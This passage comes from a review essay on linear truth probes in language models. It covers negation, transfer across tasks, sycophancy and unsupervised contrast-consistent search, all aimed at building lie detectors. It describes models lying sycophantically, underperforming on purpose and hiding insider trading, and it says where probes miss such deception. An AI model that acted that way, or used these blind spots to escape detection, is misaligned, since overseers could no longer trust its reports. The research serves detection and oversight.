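| 16 | falling | larger than the share for t_P |

These shares agree well with the algebra. If a direction's share is proportional to its squared length, t_P is about twice as long as t_G at layer 7, the same ratio as in the worked example, so a probe trained on affirmative statements should invert on negated ones. At layer 12 the two directions are equally long, and the probe should not separate true negated statements from false ones, which is what Bürger and colleagues found at layer 12 of their model. By layer 16 t_G is longer, and the probe should work on negated statements.

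For this reason, Poulis and colleagues think the two-direction picture describes one stage of the model's processing rather than a lasting property of how models represent truth. The flipping direction dominates in early layers, then fades as the general direction grows. An experimenter who looks only at layer 12 would find the two equally strong. Bürger and colleagues are still right that the two directions exist in several families of models, but their measurements do not show that both persist through the rest of the network.

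Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as mainly capturing the polarity of the sentence, that is, whether it is affirmative or negated. However, a direction that recorded only whether "not" was present would give the same score to true and false affirmative statements, and the early probes tell these apart almost perfectly. At the end of the sentence, the early layers seem to encode whether the city and country match, before the "not" has had its effect. The small artificial model in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* would produce such a feature, since it apparently compared a remembered attribute with the one in the text.

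There are limits to the evidence. The two shares add up to only about half of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and two-thirds at layer 12, so some of it seems to lie outside both directions. The four models in the study have between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement about cities and "Answer:" after it, the truth direction at the end was almost at right angles to the one they had found without the question. Leaving out "Answer:" brought the direction back close to the original. Much of the change therefore seems to come from reading the activation at the point where the model is about to reply. (Harder tasks, such as counting cities, cause failures of a different kind.)

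### Probe or model?

Using a deeper layer would not have fixed the failure of Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers on negated statements. They used activations from the last, fourth-from-last and eighth-from-last layers of LLaMA-30B, all far beyond the relative depth at which the probes in Llama-3.1-8B recover. The failure must have another cause, most likely the classifier or the model.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* attributes probes' failures on negated statements to the language model. Bao and colleagues trained four kinds of probe, including a neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's, on affirmative statements about one topic and tested them on the negations of the same statements. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model.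 In the more capable models, the kind of probe made little difference, and the neural network generalised too.

A control experiment by Bao and colleagues suggests that the probes find something in the model rather than construct it. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained the same probes on its activations. On held-out statements about animals, these probes had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for probes trained with the real weights.

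However, they set a low standard for success by counting any AUROC above 0.5, so a nearly useless probe at 0.55 passed while an inverted but informative one at 0.05 failed. They also read each model only at the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart, which was layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B, and this complicates the comparison. If the general and flipping directions are about equally strong at that layer, some topics would be slightly past the crossover and others slightly short of it, which might explain why the probes succeeded on four topics out of six. The same probes might well have succeeded on all six a few layers later.

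Layer choice is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Llama-2-7B also has 32 layers, and its probes at layer 12 failed on every topic. Its true and false statements did not separate clearly at any layer, except for Spanish translations. A weaker model may combine "not" with the rest of the sentence later, less consistently or not at all. Bao and colleagues also report that the affirmative and general directions move closer together as models become more capable, as they should if t_P shrinks relative to t_G. Testing probes at every layer of Llama-2-7B would show whether they eventually recover.

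Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, changed the wording of true and false statements in several ways. Some changes, such as typos and translation, made true statements harder to separate from false ones, but negation had no effect on how well a neural-network classifier separated them in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They infer that the model's representations are robust to negation and that the failure in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment came from the classifier.

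The difference lies in the training data. Haller and colleagues both trained and tested their classifier on negated statements, whereas Levinstein and Herrmann trained theirs mostly on affirmative ones. In the worked example, true negated statements lie at (1, −2) and false ones at (−1, 2), as far apart as the affirmative pair. A classifier trained on negated statements will separate them easily, even at a layer where a probe trained on affirmative statements inverts. The experiment by Haller and colleagues therefore shows that the model's representations of negated sentences contain information about truth, but not that the model marks truth the same way in affirmative and negated sentences. A lie detector needs truth to be marked the same way in both, because it will be used on a mix of the two.

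### How "not" reaches the end of the sentence

Two studies from 2026 examine how models process negation without using truth probes, and the layers they identify fit the layer results. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same prompts without the "not". In Llama-3.1-8B, they could tell from the activation at the negated phrase whether a "not" had come before it, almost perfectly by layer 4. Attention around layer 14 then carried the combined meaning of "not" and the phrase to the last token. For "not gas", the output of these attention layers favoured the word "solid". Blocking this attention sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts.

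Layer 14 lies between the layer where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equal and the layer where the general direction was ahead. This match is weak evidence, since one experiment gave the base model unfinished sentences and the other gave its instruction-following version finished statements. But both results are consistent with a sequence in which the model matches the city with the country early, while information about "not" is already present at the negated phrase but reaches the end of the sentence only in the middle layers, so a probe at the full stop inverts until then.

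Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found a similar delay in Google's open-weight model Gemma 3-12B. They tested questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" by swapping pieces of attention output between the plain and the negated question. The "not" acted mainly on phrases like "the capital of" in layers 8 to 11, and the effect reached the last token of the prompt in layers 22 to 25. Almost none of the effect passed directly from "not" to the last token. At the last token, "not" shifted the activation in much the same direction whatever the question. Subtracting the average shift returned the model to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

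Models can still give the wrong answer after processing the "not". The six models that Zhou and colleagues tested got 92% to 97% of the plain prompts right but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Adding "not" made the correct answer more likely relative to the wrong one in at least 95% of the pairs, but the wrong answer often remained more likely. Attention in later layers caused these errors by promoting familiar associations, such as completing "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Switching off this attention at the last token raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on negated prompts from 51% to 68%.

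Larger models also make such errors. Yoon and colleagues added "not" to questions that models had answered correctly and found that the models repeated their original answer 37% to 71% of the time. The average was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Repetition was more common when the model was more confident of the original answer. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question, and a person might also answer it carelessly. But these errors matter for lie detection, because if a probe in the middle layers classifies the negated claim correctly and the model then says "Madrid", the mismatch looks like a lie. The model may instead have failed to carry the "not" through to its output.

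### What the failures rule out

The inverted probes in early layers count against all four readings. These probes score "Paris is not in France" high, even though the sentence is false, a competent model should reject it, few people believe it, and an ordinary speaker would deny it. The early direction therefore doesn't encode anyone's view of the whole sentence. The inversion is still consistent with a crude version of the opinion reading, in which "what people commonly say" means only which words tend to appear together, because "Paris" and "France" appear together with or without a "not".

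Levinstein and Herrmann's result needs a more careful verdict because they tested one classifier on an old model. It counts clearly against the truth reading of that classifier, even the narrower version that allows for gaps in the model's information, because LLaMA-30B had enough information to classify the affirmative statements. The belief reading might be defended on the grounds that a model that misreads "not" may accept the negated sentence too, in which case a high score would correctly reflect the model's state. But a model that accepts both "The earth orbits the sun" and its negation has not understood the second claim, and it seems more accurate to say that it has registered the first one twice. The same applies to Llama-2-7B. Defending the belief reading would require evidence that these models treat the negated sentences as true in other ways, for example when they reason from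 them.

Levinstein and Herrmann also worried that a probe might track whether a sentence is commonly believed or appears in many textbooks. That worry is reasonable, but their negation test does not support it. People who believe the earth orbits the sun also reject the claim that it doesn't, so a probe that tracked common belief would have passed the test.

The general direction in the middle layers of more capable models does pass the negation test, but this doesn't help us choose between the four readings, because negating a sentence normally reverses all four labels at once. If a claim is true, and the model, the public and the speaker all accept it, then its negation is false and all of them reject it. If the labels differ for a claim, they also differ for its negation. For example, "Cracking your knuckles does not give you arthritis" is true and contradicts a popular misconception,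 so it separates truth from opinion exactly as well as the version without "not".

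## Transfer between kinds of truth and kinds of lying

A probe that works on negated statements may still fail on a new task or a new kind of lie. Researchers agree that such failures happen but disagree about how to explain them. Some conclude that a model has a separate truth direction for each task. Others think there is a common direction that a probe trained on one narrow dataset misses. The question matters for lie detection because nobody can train a probe on every way a model might deceive people.

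### The case for separate directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that different tasks have separate truth directions. They asked Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight model, questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, biology, reading comprehension and arithmetic, and labelled each answer correct or incorrect. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression probe on the activation at the end of the answer, then tested it on the other six. Probes transferred among three general-knowledge datasets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) but did much worse on most other pairs.

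To compare two probes' directions, they used cosine similarity:

cos(w_A, w_B) = w_A·w_B / (|w_A| |w_B|)

The similarity between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Most pairs of datasets scored below 0.5, while TriviaQA and Natural Questions scored above 0.7. Probes transferred better between datasets with more similar directions, with a correlation of 0.59. When a penalty forced many of the probes' weights to zero, most pairs shared less than 15% of the entries they still used.

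"Orthogonal" overstates how different some of these directions are. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional activation space would usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero. Pairs with a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 therefore have a good deal in common.

Azizian and colleagues tested transfer between tasks directly, which is better evidence than the angles between directions. They trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, and performance dropped substantially whichever task they held out. The best weighted sum of the other six directions also did worse on the seventh task than a probe trained directly on that task. A network that could choose between 16 small classifiers did no better than a linear probe. However, one linear probe trained on all seven tasks was only slightly worse than seven separate probes.

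On tasks absent from their training data, the probes accepted an average of 34% of wrong answers as correct. The most cautious way of setting the threshold reduced this to 9%, but the probes then recognised only 24% of the correct answers.

These labels record whether the model's own answer was right, and a model often believes its wrong answers. Even a probe that tracked belief perfectly would miss those errors. Signs of a likely error may also differ between tasks, since an arithmetic slip has little in common with a half-remembered date. The results are therefore stronger evidence about how well a model's mistakes can be predicted than about how it represents true and false statements.

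*Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports better transfer from simple statements to question answering in Llama-3.1-8B. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, probes trained on simple statements generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. On TriviaQA, Bao and colleagues used a probe to filter the model's answers. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct, compared with 55.3% of all answers. By these figures, it rejected 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones, so it was useful as a filter but missed most of the errors.

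### Unfamiliar wording and extra reasoning

A probe can also fail because there is little information about truth for it to find. Haller and colleagues, whose rewordings included typos, translations and the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, measured how unfamiliar the new text was to the model by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −log P(token))

Text has high perplexity when the model assigns it low probability. In the OLMo models, whose training data are public, perplexity also correlated with how often similar word sequences appeared in those data.

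Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each reworded version, so the probes did not need to transfer. Even so, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AUROC started at 0.96 or above on simple statements and fell as perplexity rose. The standardised slope was −0.43 for a linear probe and −0.64 when they asked the model whether each statement was true. With a neural-network probe on MMLU, the slope was −1.76. The decline was about as steep on the questions the model could answer correctly. Translation also lowered AUROC, but without noticeably raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity is not the whole explanation.

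Poulis and colleagues kept the wording simple and varied how much reasoning the statements required. Their harder statements involved counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." They also used equations with one, two or three operations. The results below come from layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
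|---|---|---|
| Equations with one operation | Plain, negated and joined city statements | 0.96 |
| Counting over two cities | Counting over five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting over five cities | Counting over five cities | 0.82 |
| Equations with two operations | Equations with three operations | below 0.65 |

In the first row, a direction learned from sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" also classified statements about cities. Here, changing the subject reduced accuracy less than requiring extra reasoning did. A probe can do well on two cities because the model only has to check whether both are in the country, but accuracy dropped when the list had three.

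One possible cause is that the model has not finished the count by the time it reaches the full stop, since even a probe trained on five-city statements reached only 0.82 (third row). The further drop to 0.57 is a failure of transfer, because the activations contain information that the two-city probe does not pick up. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether their models could answer these questions, and the harder statements were also longer, which may account for some of the decline.

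### Training on many datasets

If probes transfer poorly because their training data are narrow, wider data should help. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They first trained a probe only on TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions. The probe was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

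They then collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks. They trained on 41 datasets from 14 of the tasks and tested on the eight datasets from the other three, which were summarising, completing a text and answering questions from memory. Average accuracy rose to 69% with logistic regression and 70% with the difference of means. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 65%. In Mistral-7B, another open-weight model, the difference of means reached 77%.

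The variety of the data mattered more than the amount. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. We would expect this if each dataset has its own misleading features, because more examples from the same dataset repeat those features, while examples from other datasets help cancel them.

The result supports a common direction because the probe wasn't trained on the three test tasks. But 70% accuracy is far too low for a lie detector, and accuracy varied from 59% on Natural Questions to 83% on a set of science questions. Some of the labels are also only loosely about truth. In one text-completion dataset, the "correct" item is the sensible ending to a short story, so the probe may partly detect whether an answer fits its question. The probe also combines attention outputs from several layers, whereas a truth direction in the usual sense belongs to one layer.

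Liu and colleagues' results may differ from those of Azizian and colleagues because the two studies used different sources of false answers. Liu and colleagues took most of theirs from the wrong options in multiple-choice questions or had another model write them. Azizian and colleagues used the tested model's own errors, which were plausible enough for that model to produce.

### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lying

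*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, which Ying and colleagues published in February 2026, tries to reconcile these findings. Its hypothesis is that a model has truth directions of varying generality, some of which work across every domain, some across a few and some in only one. The main experiments use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and cover five kinds of truth:

- **Definitional:** "A triangle has three sides"
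- **Empirical:** "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
- **Logical:** "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"
- **Fictional:** "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- **Ethical:** judgements of whether an action, such as lying to a jury, is wrong

Each of the first four sets has about 1,200 claims, half of them false, and the ethical set has 4,000. Ying and colleagues presented each claim in the first four sets as the model's reply to a request for a fact. In the ethical set, the reply judged an action the user had described.

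They also built a dataset of sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. They first asked the model science and mathematics questions without context, then asked again with a short biography of an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who preferred a particular answer. They counted it as a lie if the model dropped its original answer for the expert's. In the matching honest case, the same expert preferred the model's original answer and the model kept it.

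The last new dataset pairs true and false statements with the user instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." Ying and colleagues label the true statements as lies because only the false ones follow this instruction.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional truths | Empirical truths | 0.99 |
| Any one of the five kinds | Sycophantic lying, or pretended dishonesty | about 0.55 |
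| Pretended dishonesty | The five kinds | about 0.28 |
| Everything together | Each dataset | close to a probe trained on that dataset |

Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked on the others. They also detected some lies in existing tests, which cover concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance.

The probes' success on fictional claims counts against a strict truth reading. Frodo never existed, so "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is not literally true, yet the probes separate it from false claims about fiction. Even if everyone understands the sentence to mean "in the story", the direction has to track what a claim means in context, which any of the other three readings can explain more easily.

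Pretended dishonesty gives a stranger result. A dishonest person usually knows the truth, so the truth, the model's belief, common opinion and the simulated speaker's belief should all agree about each statement. Whichever of these a probe trained on the five kinds tracks, it should give the true statements high scores. The dataset labels those statements as lies, so the AUROC should be near 0, but it is 0.55. The instruction seems to weaken or rotate the direction, although a probe trained under this instruction still separates the statements almost perfectly.

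The 0.28 in the opposite direction partly reflects the labels. If we swap them so that true statements count as true, it becomes 0.72, which suggests moderate transfer. (Probes can also change their verdicts within a single conversation.)

### Lying to an expert, or deferring to one?

Persuasion may explain the near-chance score on sycophancy more simply than a separate direction for flattery does. A model that changes its answer after hearing from a Stanford professor may believe the new answer, in which case it is not lying. A probe that detects belief should then score the changed answer as high as an unchanged one, giving an AUROC of about 0.5.

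The model's behaviour is compatible with this. Llama-70B switched to the expert's answer in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it was more confident of its original answer. A person who took an expert's word on uncertain questions would do the same, but so might someone who flattered only when unlikely to be caught.

The evidence here fits less well with the interpretation that the probe tracks truth. Ying and colleagues repeated the experiment using only questions the model had originally answered correctly, so every changed answer was wrong. If the probe tracked the facts wherever the model had the relevant information, it should have separated these cases well, but the results hardly changed.

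A probe trained on the sycophancy data was nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind, so the activations clearly differ between the two cases. But the user's preferred answer also differs, and the probe may only detect whether that answer matches the one the model would otherwise have given. To distinguish lying from persuasion, one could later ask the model which answer it would rely on, either with the expert's opinion removed from the conversation or with an incentive to be accurate.

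### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Ying and colleagues also compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with chat versions, which are trained further to act as assistants (post-training). In the base versions of the 70B and 8B Llama models, probes trained on the first four kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and 0.59. The directions were also less similar in the chat versions.

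For plain facts, by contrast, Du and colleagues found that the base model's direction worked about as well in the instruction-following version as that version's own direction. Post-training may therefore leave the direction for simple claims mostly intact but change how it relates to disagreement with a user.

Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation could explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. Their evidence is only correlational, since they did not reverse the change in the activations and check whether the model became less sycophantic. The persuasion account is also consistent with the separation, because if post-training teaches a model to take users' claims seriously, its changed answers would look less like ordinary falsehoods. The evidence for the pattern is weaker in two Qwen models, where it appeared only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights.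 Even 0.74 is too low for reliable detection.

### A better measure of similarity

The ordinary cosine similarity between probes was near zero for most pairs of domains, including definitional and empirical truths, where transfer was almost perfect. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted it by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

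The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations. The fraction is therefore the correlation between the two sets of scores.

Suppose the first entry of an activation has a variance of 25, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. Let the probes be w_A = (1, 5) and w_B = (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 25)/26 = −0.92, so they seem nearly opposite. Weighting each entry by its variance gives a cosine of (25 − 0.25)/(25 + 0.25) = 0.98. The probes differ only in the sign of their weight on the second entry, which hardly varies, so they give almost the same scores. Real activations also vary little in most directions. Ying and colleagues estimate that theirs have fewer than 200 effective dimensions out of 8,192.

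Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the weighted cosine's R² was at least 0.95, while the ordinary cosine's fell as low as 0.01.

The close fit is not very surprising if we view the measure as a correlation between scores. A probe trained on the test domain orders its statements almost perfectly, so any other probe will succeed there to the extent that its scores agree with that probe's. The measure also requires labelled data from the test domain, so it cannot predict whether a probe will fail on a kind of lie that nobody has collected yet. It does show that the low ordinary cosines in Azizian and colleagues are weak evidence for separate directions. This criticism does not apply to their failed transfer to new tasks, which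 does not depend on how one measures angles.

### Does failed transfer rule out a common direction?

Two domains can share a truth direction even if a probe trained on one fails on the other, as already seen with negation. If the general direction is t_G = (1, 0) and the flipping direction is t_P = (0, 1), true affirmative statements lie at (1, 1) and true negated ones at (1, −1). A probe trained on affirmative statements then gives every negated statement a score of 0, yet t_G separates true from false for both kinds of statement.

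Successfully training a probe on two subjects together also doesn't show whether they share a truth direction. Suppose that subjects A and B each have their own direction, with true statements about A at (0, 1.4), true statements about B at (1.4, 0) and false ones at the opposite points. A probe trained on A gives 0 for everything about B. A probe trained on both has weights proportional to (1, 1) and classifies all the statements correctly, even though the subjects appear to share nothing. Apart from rounding, this is the arrangement for negation rotated by 45 degrees. Whether we say that A and B have a common direction therefore depends on how we choose to describe the arrangement, and no probe result on these two subjects alone could settle it.

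Researchers can get new evidence by testing a probe trained on subjects A and B on a third subject, C. The probe should work on C if the model represents truth the same way everywhere, and fail if each subject has its own direction. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on every domain in which they tested it, so they showed that one direction can separate all of these datasets, but not that it would catch a new kind of lie. They warn that new kinds of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

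Experiments on domains absent from training give mixed results. Truth directions transfer among the five kinds of truth and from single-step sums to cities, which is hard to explain unless simple claims share a feature. Liu and colleagues found weaker transfer to new tasks, and Azizian and colleagues found little. Simple claims therefore probably share a feature, but the evidence that it extends to a model's own mistakes or to sycophancy is poor.

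### Separating general from specific directions

Ying and colleagues tried to isolate directions of different generality by repeatedly removing information. They trained a probe on all domains, took its direction v (scaled to length 1) and removed that component from every activation:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

They then trained another probe on what remained and repeated the process. The first five general directions worked well across the domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading.

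Next, they removed further directions shared by smaller groups of domains, then trained probes on one domain at a time. The resulting directions still classified their own domain accurately but were mostly near chance on the others. The poor transfer is partly a result of this method, because the earlier steps had removed whatever the domains shared. The high accuracy that remained within each domain is more informative.

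Some of that accuracy may be unrelated to truth. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote most of the claims for the first four kinds of truth, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced misleading features. For instance, if Gemini's false claims about fiction tended to share a style, a probe could learn to detect that style instead of falsehood.

In a second experiment, they erased the linear information about one kind of truth and retrained all the probes. Probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly in their own domains. These probes transferred well to some of the remaining domains but failed on others, depending on which kind of truth had been erased. A model fitted to these results assigned most of the shared information to groups of three to six domains. This suggests a set of overlapping directions more than a single general direction with small domain-specific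 additions.

### Steering with general and specific directions

To find out whether these directions affect what a model says, Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,024 factual questions from a verified version of SimpleQA. For each question q, they compared the correct answer a⁺ with a wrong answer a⁻ of the same type, such as another person's name:

diff(q) = log P(a⁺ | q) − log P(a⁻ | q)

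They then added a fixed multiple of one direction at layer 15 and measured the change in this difference. A positive change means a shift toward the correct answer. The change averaged +0.05 across 14 domain-specific directions and was −0.07 for the general direction.

Both effects are very small. A change of +0.05 multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by e^0.05, or about 1.05. Considering only these two answers, that would raise the probability of the correct one from 80% to 80.8%. The general direction would lower it from 80% to 78.9%.

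Steering had almost no effect when the model initially preferred the wrong answer, which is where it would have been most useful. When the model was already very confident of the correct answer, the domain-specific directions added about 0.10 and the general direction subtracted about 0.11. The helpful directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

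Ying and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the choice of test. SimpleQA consists of factual questions, and most of the domain-specific directions also came from factual data, whereas the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy. The sycophancy direction alone did even more harm than the general one, which supports this explanation. The directions might rank differently on a test in which users pressed for wrong answers.

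They also suggest that the general direction may be a sum of domain-specific directions, and that only the domain-specific ones influence the output. The general direction would then be useful for monitoring but not for steering. However, it cannot be a sum of the domain-specific directions in this test, because the removal procedure makes them orthogonal to it, and vectors orthogonal to a direction cannot add up to it. For the suggestion to hold, the general direction would have to be a sum of other domain-specific features, which the first stage of the procedure had already removed. Testing this would require steering with single-domain directions taken before any removal, and at more than the one strength they report.

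## Named speakers who disagree with the facts: the Alice and Bob experiments

An experimenter can separate what a speaker believes from what is true by writing a prompt in which the speaker is wrong. Researchers did this in 2023 with characters called Alice and Bob, and their results seem to conflict. In one set of experiments, probes recovered Alice's opinion rather than the facts. In another, probes mostly gave the right answer while the model gave Bob's wrong one. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers trained their probes, especially from the use of a method that needs no labels.

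### A probe that needs no labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced this method, contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They designed it for questions that people cannot label reliably. Instead of labels, it uses the logical rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

The method starts from contrast pairs, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The experimenter records the activation at the end of each text, then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. Without this step, the probe could simply learn which word came last. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

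L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second measures confidence and is needed because a probe could otherwise be perfectly consistent by outputting 0.5 for everything.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss | Answer to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Yes |
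| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | undecided |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | undecided |

The answer comes from averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first row the average is 0.85, which counts as "Yes". The second row has the same loss but the opposite answer, so the loss cannot determine which end of the direction is "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result.

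They tested six models, all small by present standards, on ten datasets of questions with two possible answers. Excluding one model that had trained on most of these datasets, their method had an average accuracy of 71.2%. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment that made them choose each answer equally often. Logistic regression trained with labels gave 83.7%.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions and wrong answers. In UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, this lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This may be evidence that the probe finds what the model believes rather than what it is about to say, but the prefix had a large effect on only one of the six models. As Huben (2022) pointed out in *My reservations about discovering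 latent knowledge*, the test therefore shows little about whether the method is robust. Burns and colleagues add that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, which suggests that the unusual format caused the drop in the model's accuracy. They did not test any model that was lying.

### Other features that satisfy the loss

The case for the method depended on few features other than truth being consistent across negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can be. Let h be such a property, equal to 1 or 0 for each question, and let the probe output

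p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the confidence term is 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. Suppose h is 1 when Alice would say yes and 0 when she would say no. If Alice thinks cats are not mammals, then for the question of whether cats are mammals, the probe outputs 0 for "Yes" and 1 for "No", and its loss is 0.

A second theorem covers probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1. Any such probe can be changed to give any other set of answers by replacing each probability p with 1 − p on the questions where the two sets differ. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which are equally consistent. The loss stays the same if the confidence term is corrected to treat probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, and Farquhar and colleagues also use this correction in their experiments.

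The theorems show that such probes exist in principle, but not that they can be linear or that training would find them. Both depend on what the model's activations contain. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, examined this using UnifiedQA and GPT-J, on datasets where a probe trained with labels was at least 90% accurate. One probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as separate probes, so the method finds something the datasets share. However, probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because the scoring counts whichever is higher, a probe's accuracy or the accuracy with its answers flipped, so 25% becomes 75%. On new questions, the trained probes' loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss a probe would get by outputting 0.4 for every text.

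Roger then trained a series of probes, each with a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. In UnifiedQA, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second was 91% accurate. He concluded that there are many truth-like features and that it may be hard to tell which corresponds to the model's beliefs.

One of the method's inventors replied that the 20 directions might all sort statements in the same way. For example, if every true statement lies at (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, …, −1), any single coordinate separates them perfectly, although the activations encode only one distinction. Roger also found that removing the difference of class means reduced accuracy to about 50%, as would happen in this example. Twenty perpendicular directions are therefore not evidence of 20 different meanings.

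The method tends to find whichever contrast is most prominent in the activations, which in plain city statements is truth. This follows from the confidence term in its loss, which favours large scores. For a weight vector of fixed length, the largest scores lie along the directions in which activations vary most. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama-2-7B with the full loss and with each of its two terms alone. On city statements, accuracy was 99% with the full loss, 98% with the confidence term alone, and 70% with the consistency term alone. Ruling out the trivial 0.5 solution in other ways did not make up for the missing confidence term.

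### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when something else is more prominent. They compared contrast-consistent search with two standard methods that also use no labels. One takes the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most (the first principal component), and the other divides the differences into two clusters. The main experiments used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and the task was to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. Each contrast pair contained two copies of a review, each followed by a different label.

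In the first experiment, they randomly added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. All three methods had done well on the ordinary prompts, but with the extra words, accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%. The two standard methods separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts instead, and so did many of the 50 contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting weights.

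This result is odd because both texts in a pair end with the same extra word, so a direction that recorded only "Banana" would give them the same score and violate the consistency term. The probe must use a feature that favours "positive" over "negative" when the texts end with one word, and the reverse when they end with the other. Chinchilla's activations evidently contain such a feature, although nothing in the task requires it.

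The second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with and copies. After the review, it said either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. It then asked "What do you think?" and ended with "I think it is" and one of the two labels. All three methods recovered Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly on the review's actual sentiment. This happened at every layer of Chinchilla tested. In T5-11B, an older Google model, a single statement of Alice's opinion was enough to produce the same result. T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of that model trained to follow instructions, needed several repetitions before it showed a similar pattern.

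The model's activations still encoded whether each review was positive. In a plot of them, the pairs separated first by Alice's opinion and then, within each group, by the review's sentiment. A logistic regression probe trained with labels also classified the reviews well, though its accuracy was measured on its training examples. The label-free methods found Alice's opinion, which was the larger of the two distinctions.

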